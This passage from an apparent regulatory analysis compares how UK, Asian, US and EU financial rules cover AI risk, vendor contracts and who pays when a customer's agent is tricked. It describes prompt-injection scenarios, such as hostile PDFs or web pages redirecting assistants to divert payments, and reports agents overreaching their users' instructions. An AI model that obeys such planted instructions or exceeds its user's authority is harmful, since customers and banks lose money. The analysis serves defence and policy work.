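UK regulators have decided against special rules for AI. In 2024 the government asked the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, how they would apply its five principles for AI. Both replied that their existing rules were broadly sufficient.

#### The PRA's model risk principles

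The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, issued in May 2023 and effective a year later, is the closest UK equivalent to the old American SR 11-7. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* lists it among the main national guidelines on model risk. The statement's five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce risk when a model has weaknesses.

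SS1/23 applies to banks that have the PRA's permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. It defines a model broadly, as a quantitative method that turns input into output, and allows both to be qualitative. An LLM that summarises a customer's letter can fit that definition, whereas the new US guidance excludes such a tool.

The statement treats explainability as one factor in judging how complex a model is, and more complex models should get closer scrutiny. It doesn't require a bank to explain every output, and it doesn't cover prompt injection. A validator could still raise prompt injection, because validators are supposed to find a model's limitations, and a model that a stranger can redirect has a serious one. SS1/23 sets expectations, not rules, but a bank that disregarded it would have to answer to the supervisor that wrote it.

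#### The FCA's existing rules

The FCA has matched each of the government's AI principles to parts of its own rulebook. According to Latham & Watkins, security and robustness correspond to the duties to act with skill and care and to control risks properly, and to more detailed rules on systems and outsourcing. Transparency and explainability correspond to the duty to communicate clearly with clients and to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers.

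Both duties in that second match are about what customers understand, and neither requires a firm to know how its model works internally. If a UK bank's app refuses a customer an overdraft, the FCA's rules concern whether the customer gets clear and fair information, which the bank can provide with a scorecard, an experiment or a well-trained member of staff.

These rules are binding, and they can apply to prompt injection without naming it. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Blue41 published its test on bunq in April 2026, so a UK bank would now find it hard to argue that an attack through a payment reference was unforeseeable. The Consumer Duty would give less protection to the cleaning contractor, because the contractor is a supplier and not a retail customer. In that case, the FCA would have to rely on the brokerage firm's duty to control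 its own risks.

#### Is that enough guidance?

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the UK's regulators and finance ministry of a "wait and see" approach that exposes consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It said firms have "little practical clarity" about how existing rules apply to AI, and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. Under UK rules, a named senior manager can be personally accountable for failures in their area, so a manager who signs off an AI agent has a strong interest in that guidance.

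The regulators rejected the description but accepted much of the advice. The FCA said it would share further guidance, and in July it still planned to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year. The FCA and the Bank of England also explained their plans for stress and scenario tests.

The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned and published in July, supported the existing approach and recommended no new AI-specific rules. But it agreed that firms need more clarity, particularly as AI becomes more autonomous, and suggested that the FCA might need new powers over system-wide risks. Supervising firms individually can miss these risks. If one attack text works on a model that twenty banks use, each bank's risk assessment might look acceptable even if their combined exposure is unacceptable.

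There is a good case for general rules. Firms that responded to the regulators' 2022 discussion paper did not want a legal definition of AI or duties specific to it, and the EU's trouble with logistic regression and its postponed deadlines lend some support to their view. A rule against foreseeable harm won't become outdated when the next model appears. But it specifies only the result a bank must avoid, and two competent banks could reach very different conclusions about how many hostile documents to include in their tests. The most specific British advice on prompt injection still comes from David C at the National Cyber Security Centre, which does not regulate financial firms. The FCA could make its examples much more useful by including a payment assistant that has failed a test with hostile documents.

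### Singapore and Hong Kong

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's whole financial sector, proposed *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* for all financial institutions and invited comments until the end of January 2026. The draft explicitly covers generative AI and AI agents. It would have each institution keep an inventory of its AI and rate every use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. Institutions would then match their controls to the rating, in areas including explainability, human oversight, testing and system changes.

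A firm could easily apply the three ratings to the invoice assistant. A wrong payment of $18,400 has a moderate impact, and the LLM is highly complex. Reliance is low if the clerk opens each PDF and high if the clerk reads only the assistant's summary. The same software could therefore need different controls at two firms, which is sensible because a prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when the clerk doesn't check the PDFs.

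MAS had already covered manipulation in a separate 2024 paper on the cyber risks of generative AI, which discussed attacks on a firm's own models and their outputs, along with deepfakes and phishing. MAS's 2018 principles for fair and ethical use of AI state that customers should be able to find out, on request, what data a firm used in an automated decision about them and how that data affected the decision. The Court of Justice later required something similar in C-203/22, but the Singapore principles are voluntary.

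MAS guidelines are not legally binding, and breaking them is not an offence, but they influence how MAS rates an institution's risk. The draft proposed a 12-month transition period after MAS issues the final version, so an institution needs the final text and its date before it sets its own deadlines.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, published high-level principles on AI in 2019. Under these principles, banks should make AI applications explainable in proportion to their importance, keep records that make them auditable and maintain effective cybersecurity. In an August 2024 circular on generative AI and consumers, the HKMA told banks to keep a human in the loop for customer-facing uses early in deployment. Banks should also let customers opt out of generative AI where possible, or otherwise let them request a review.

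An opt-out is unusual among these regimes. It lets a customer who distrusts the model ask for a person instead of relying on an explanation. It would not protect a customer who willingly uses the assistant and receives a false message through it. The human in the loop might, but only if someone reads each reply before it reaches the customer, which few banks could afford in a busy chat service.

The HKMA also runs a sandbox where banks try out generative AI under its supervision. The first group had 15 use cases from 10 banks. The second, announced in 2025, had 27 use cases from 20 banks and put more emphasis on using AI to check the output of other AI.

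### The Financial Stability Board's consultation

All these jurisdictions, like the United States, belong to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI on 10 June 2026. The FSB can't impose rules on banks, but its members often build on its texts. A common text would be particularly useful to a bank supervised in several of these jurisdictions.

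One consultation question was whether the proposed practices strike the right balance between the risks of AI in general and those of newer forms, including generative and agentic AI. AEPROSER, the Spanish outsourcing association, replied that the balance was generally right but suggested organizing governance around opacity instead of particular technologies. A firm would decide how much opacity it can manage in each use and apply the same limit to any new kind of model.

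A limit on opacity is attractive for loan decisions, where a firm has to give reasons. It works less well for prompt injection, where the harm depends mostly on the tool's permissions, so it would need a matching limit on permissions.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Manipulated inputs | Explanation | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requires resistance to attack; prompt injection not named | The system's role and the main elements of a decision | Yes, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
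| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | General duty to keep personal data secure | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, now |
| PRA's SS1/23 | Not named; validators look for limitations | A factor in how closely to scrutinize a model | Supervisory expectations |
| FCA's existing rules | Not named; duties to control risk and avoid foreseeable harm | Clear communication with customers | Yes, but not specific to AI |
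| MAS's draft guidelines | Testing and monitoring; a separate 2024 paper covers manipulation | Controls in proportion to risk | Proposed in 2025; guidelines, not law |
| HKMA's principles and circular | Effective cybersecurity | In proportion to importance; opt-out or review | Supervisory guidance |
| FSB's consultation | Cyber risks in general | One of several aims, with accountability and traceability | No |

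### Where the duties pull in different directions

The requirements differ mostly in degree, so a bank active in several places can often satisfy all of them by following the strictest. It may have little choice, because Latham & Watkins note that the AI Act can apply to a UK firm if people in the EU use its system's output. A London bank that assesses an Irish customer for a mortgage could therefore be subject to the Act, the GDPR and the FCA's rules for a single decision. C-203/22 does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account. A bank that wrote an explanation to the Court's standard could use much the same text for EU and UK customers.

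Record keeping is harder because an investigator of a prompt injection wants the full context, perhaps for years, while the GDPR lets a firm keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Brokers under US rules typically keep evidence of attacks for six years. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. A bank can justify keeping an EU applicant's bank statement for an investigation if it contains hidden instructions, but would struggle to justify keeping every other applicant's statement for six years in case one turns out to contain an attack. The bank therefore needs to search for attacks early, while it still has the evidence.

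A duty to explain can also conflict with a duty of secrecy. Anti-money-laundering laws generally forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them to the authorities. If the bank freezes a customer's account, the customer may ask why, and an LLM that drafts the reply could reveal the report if it is in the model's context. EU law allows exceptions to both rights of explanation in such cases, which protect a bank that stays silent. The model could still disclose the report, so the software should keep it out of the context of any tool that writes to customers.

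The conflict over upgrades is harder to resolve. From December 2027, a bank with an older credit tool in the EU will have a legal reason to leave the tool's design unchanged. But its supervisors in London, Singapore and Hong Kong will expect it to respond to known weaknesses, and the best response to a new attack may be a new model. The bank could run different versions in different places, but then it would have to validate, monitor and keep records for each, and its EU customers would have the version that is easier to attack.

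## Who is responsible when the model or agent belongs to someone else?

Supervisors hold a bank responsible for the results of a model even when a vendor controls it. Most financial firms rent their models, so the vendor holds the weights, decides when to change them and runs the main tests for prompt injection. A bank can keep or replace a model only if the vendor still offers the version it wants.

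Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer uses their own AI agent. The bank has no contract with the agent's developer and may not know that software is using the account.

### What a bank can get by contract

A contract can give a bank some of the evidence it can't produce itself. The table shows what a large customer can often obtain and what vendors tend to refuse.

| The bank wants | Often available | Rarely available |
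|---|---|---|
| Test results | The developer's published tests | A guaranteed attack success rate |
| Notice of changes | A dated model version and notice of its retirement | Notice of every change to the filters around the model |
| Logs | Inputs and outputs, if the bank saves them | The model's full reasoning |
| Audit rights | Independent auditors' reports, and inspection rights from some cloud providers | Access to the weights or training data |
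| Incident reports | Notice of a breach of the bank's own data | Early warning of a flaw that someone found elsewhere |
| Compensation | Payment up to a cap | Payment of the whole loss |

Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI sells dated versions of its models. Microsoft offers regulated financial firms a contract amendment with rights to examine its services. Independent auditors' reports are easier to get, but the most common kind, a SOC 2 report, covers matters such as who can access the vendor's systems, so a vendor could get an excellent report even if its model follows instructions embedded in a supplier's PDF.

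A bank should therefore run its own injection tests, but it should get the vendor's written permission first, because usage policies commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

Vendors can reasonably refuse some requests. No vendor can honestly guarantee that a model will resist every injection, and warning every customer about an unfixed flaw could help attackers. In the EchoLeak case, the researchers published the details only after Microsoft had fixed Copilot. A bank could still ask for a confidential report after a flaw is fixed, to search its own records for signs of an attack.

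Compensation is the weakest part of these contracts. An opinion article in American Banker reports that vendors cap their liability at 12 months of fees. Suppose the brokerage firm pays $30,000 a year for its invoice assistant, and one attack diverts the payments on ten invoices of $18,400 each. The firm loses $184,000 and could recover at most $30,000 from the vendor, even if it proved that the vendor was at fault. Insurance may not cover the rest, because since January US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

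### Rules on outside providers

#### United States

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued nonbinding joint guidance on outside providers in June 2023. *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (Federal Register, 2023) states that using third parties "does not remove the need for sound risk management", and that third parties with new technologies may present elevated risks. It covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination.

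The agencies also recognized that a bank may have little negotiating power and should then understand the limits and risks that result. If a vendor won't share its injection tests, for example, the bank could still use the model to draft summaries but not to prepare payments.

Small firms, which typically leave security controls to their vendors, have the least power to negotiate. FINRA warns that a vendor's controls may differ from the firm's own, and that the risk grows if the vendor's tool can reach the firm's other systems. Even a five-person brokerage that can't change a large vendor's contract can usually decide which mailboxes and folders to connect to the tool.

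The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets US federal agencies directly examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. The American Bankers Association has asked regulators to examine more providers and to support shared standards for due diligence, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a paper by several trade groups, proposes certification and treats the 1962 Act as a tool for holding vendors accountable.

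Shared standards would help, since thousands of banks can't each negotiate for the same test results. They might also offset some of the vendors' market power. The OCC, which counts AI suppliers among essential providers, has warned that consolidation among these providers can reduce the competitive pressure on them. But a certificate for a model would not cover the tools and permissions that each bank adds.

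#### European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes much of this binding. Contracts for technology services must state, among other things, where the provider processes data and how it will help during an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit.

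The provider of such a service must also report developments that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. This duty may not cover model updates. If the contract measures only uptime and response speed, an update could make the model more vulnerable to prompt injection without affecting either. A bank should make sure the contract explicitly covers model changes.

DORA also gives EU authorities direct oversight of providers they designate as critical. The authorities can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. A provider that refuses to cooperate with an information request or inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A provider can decline a recommendation, but national supervisors can then, as a last resort, require banks to stop using its service.

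The first list of critical providers, from November 2025, had 19 names. It included Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, whose parent groups develop AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The same model may therefore be subject to oversight when a bank buys it through one of those clouds, but not when the bank buys it directly from its developer.

#### United Kingdom

The UK's critical third parties regime has a similar purpose to the EU's. The Treasury designates providers whose failure could threaten financial stability, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then set rules for their services to financial firms, require incident reports and investigate. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any providers, and asked it to designate the major AI and cloud companies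 by the end of 2026. Banks should check both the EU and UK lists for later additions.

Designation would not relieve a bank of its own duties under either regime. Both regimes were designed mainly to deal with outages and cyberattacks. A model that keeps running while it follows an outsider's instructions is a less obvious failure, and the authorities would have to decide to look for it.

### Agents that customers bring themselves

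None of these contracts covers an agent that a customer brings to the bank. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, and other developers were adding tools for personal finance. That month six major banks warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks also published principles for purchases by agents, although *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) notes that payment companies and other technology firms were already moving ahead.

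In October, Axios reported that major US banks were finding unvetted agents inside customers' accounts. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, the customers had generally given the agents permission and shared their login details with them, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

These findings come mostly from unnamed sources, and Mills gives no count of agents or losses. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents accessing its platforms. The report also doesn't establish that anyone used prompt injection. An agent that seems to ignore its user might have followed instructions planted in a web page, overreached to finish a task, or followed a broad instruction that the bank never saw. Many banks can't tell these cases apart, and one executive told Mills that it was hard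 even to know whether a user had authorized an agent.

#### How the banks responded

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab reacted by stopping outside agents from making payments, and that all four announced this within one week. Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. Approved connections could still read balances, as budgeting apps have done for years.

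Read-only access is a sensible limit because an injected instruction can't use it to send money. But it doesn't protect the customer's privacy, since an agent that reads a hostile page could still send someone the account balance. And if customers keep sharing their passwords, the agent has the same access they do.

The banks also changed their terms. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on several US outlets, describes Citi's new terms from November. If a customer gives an agent their login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorized, even if it goes beyond the customer's instructions. The same applies if the login leaks and someone else uses it. Citi accepts no duty to check an agent's actions against the customer's instructions, except where the law provides otherwise.

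PNC and Citizens took similar positions that month. Wells Fargo's terms, effective 24 November, cover even transactions the customer did not want or intend.

Besides security, the banks have a financial motive for restricting agents, which could move a customer's idle cash to a higher-interest account in seconds. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

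The security concern is still real, because tests show that some current agents can be redirected. But preventing theft and keeping deposits lead to different rules. A bank worried about losing deposits would most want to block transfers to a savings account that it had confirmed was the customer's own, which a bank worried only about theft would have much less reason to block.

#### What the OCC's framework adds

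The OCC's November framework mentions outside agents in its component on operational resilience. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may document and test how it would detect, contain and suspend failures in its more consequential uses of AI, and this planning may include external agents that interact through the bank's channels. For example, a bank could test whether it can cut off a misbehaving agent without locking out the customer, which would be difficult if both used the same password. The firm's summary includes no rule on who bears a loss.

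### Who pays for an injected payment?

Suppose a customer gives a personal agent their bank login and asks it to find a holiday apartment. The agent reads a web page with injected instructions and sends $2,000 from the customer's current account to a criminal. The customer notices the next day and tells the bank.

#### Under US law

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, limit a consumer's losses from unauthorized transfers. A customer who reports a stolen login within two business days of discovering the theft generally loses no more than $50. After that, the limit can rise to $500, and a customer who takes more than 60 days to report an unauthorized transfer shown on a statement can lose more. So the main question is whether the $2,000 transfer was unauthorized.

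Regulation E defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts, without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access. Under the official commentary, if such a person, for example a family member or co-worker, exceeds their authority, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

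The rule defines a person as a human being or an organization, and an agent is neither. That leaves at least three ways to read the case:

| Who started the transfer? | Argument | Customer's likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | The agent is a tool, like a web browser | $2,000 |
| The agent's developer | The customer gave it the login, and it exceeded its authority | $2,000 |
| The criminal | The criminal redirected the agent and never had any authority | $50 or less |

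The second reading works poorly if the agent runs on the customer's own computer, because the developer may never have received the login. The third reading fits the purpose of the law best, but a bank would argue that tricking the customer's agent is no different from tricking the customer. Under US law, a customer whom a criminal tricks into sending money generally gets no refund, because the customer started the transfer.

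The commentary is clearer about stolen logins. If a criminal obtains a login from a consumer through fraud or robbery and uses it to make a transfer, the transfer is unauthorized. Citi's terms are therefore harder to defend where they cover a hacker than where they cover the agent itself. The Act also puts the burden of proving authorization on the bank. It bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, so a bank can't contract out of the liability limits. The bank's terms may still influence a court's view of what the customer authorized, and may discourage customers from making a claim.

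According to 송, the news site Startup Fortune found no sign that a court or regulator has tested this question. Albu reports that officials who were told of the banks' restrictions think the law may need clarification. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect the spread of agents to make litigation more likely.

#### Under EU law

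The EU's second Payment Services Directive gives a similar customer stronger rights. A payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. The bank must generally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss, unless they acted fraudulently or broke their security duties intentionally or through gross negligence. A record that someone used the customer's login is not necessarily enough to prove consent.

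The outcome depends heavily on how the customer or agent approved the payment. For most online payments, the bank must use two-factor authentication with a code tied to the amount and the payee. If the customer approved a phone screen showing the criminal's account and the correct amount, the bank has a good case that the customer consented. If the agent read the code from the customer's messages and entered it, the customer has a better case. The bank would then argue that sharing both the login and the codes was gross negligence, but the directive doesn't settle whether sharing them with a popular AI assistant counts.

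Euro-area banks must also check whether the payee's name matches the account number before they send a transfer. The check can expose a false payee, but an agent using the website for the customer may dismiss the warning before the customer sees it.

EU law protects customers better when an agent's developer is licensed to start payments. Banks must accept licensed developers if the customer consents. If a payment turns out to be unauthorized, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the developer if the developer was responsible, so the customer doesn't have to show which company failed. Customers don't get this protection when an unlicensed agent uses their password. The EU has been replacing the directive behind these rules with a regulation that broadens refunds for some kinds of fraud, but the regulation does not yet apply.

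These refund rules mainly protect consumers. The brokerage firm whose $18,400 payment was misdirected would have to rely on commercial law and its contract with its bank. Its claim would be weak because its own clerk released the payment.

### What each side argues

Banks argue that customers should answer for software they chose, because the bank did not vet it and can't monitor it. Citi says it changed its terms to make customers' responsibility clear and help them understand the risk of sharing their login details. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), an account of a banking conference, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent developers on liability rules.

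Agent developers have an interest in letting customers choose which software can use their accounts, and financial technology companies have long argued for that choice in disputes over data sharing. Developers also point to their safeguards. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the model to refuse bank transfers and to ask before taking consequential actions. But developers have accepted little financial responsibility. OpenAI's 2025 terms for US consumers limited its liability to $100 or the customer's last 12 months of fees, whichever was greater. A customer on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240 of the $2,000.

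Consumer advocates start from the premise that the customer could not have prevented the loss. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, has long argued that the law should protect people whom criminals trick into sending money. Such protection would remove the banks' best argument in this case. California officials are also examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

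The banks are right that they can't judge instructions they never see, but that doesn't justify making customers bear every loss. It is a reason to give agents their own credentials, so that the customer can set permitted payees and a spending limit, and the bank knows when an agent is acting. If the bank lets through a payment that breaks those limits, it should bear the loss. If an injected payment stays within them, the developer should bear the loss, because it controls the model's defences and probably holds the record of what the agent read. The customer should bear the loss only for payments they approved on a screen that the agent could not alter.
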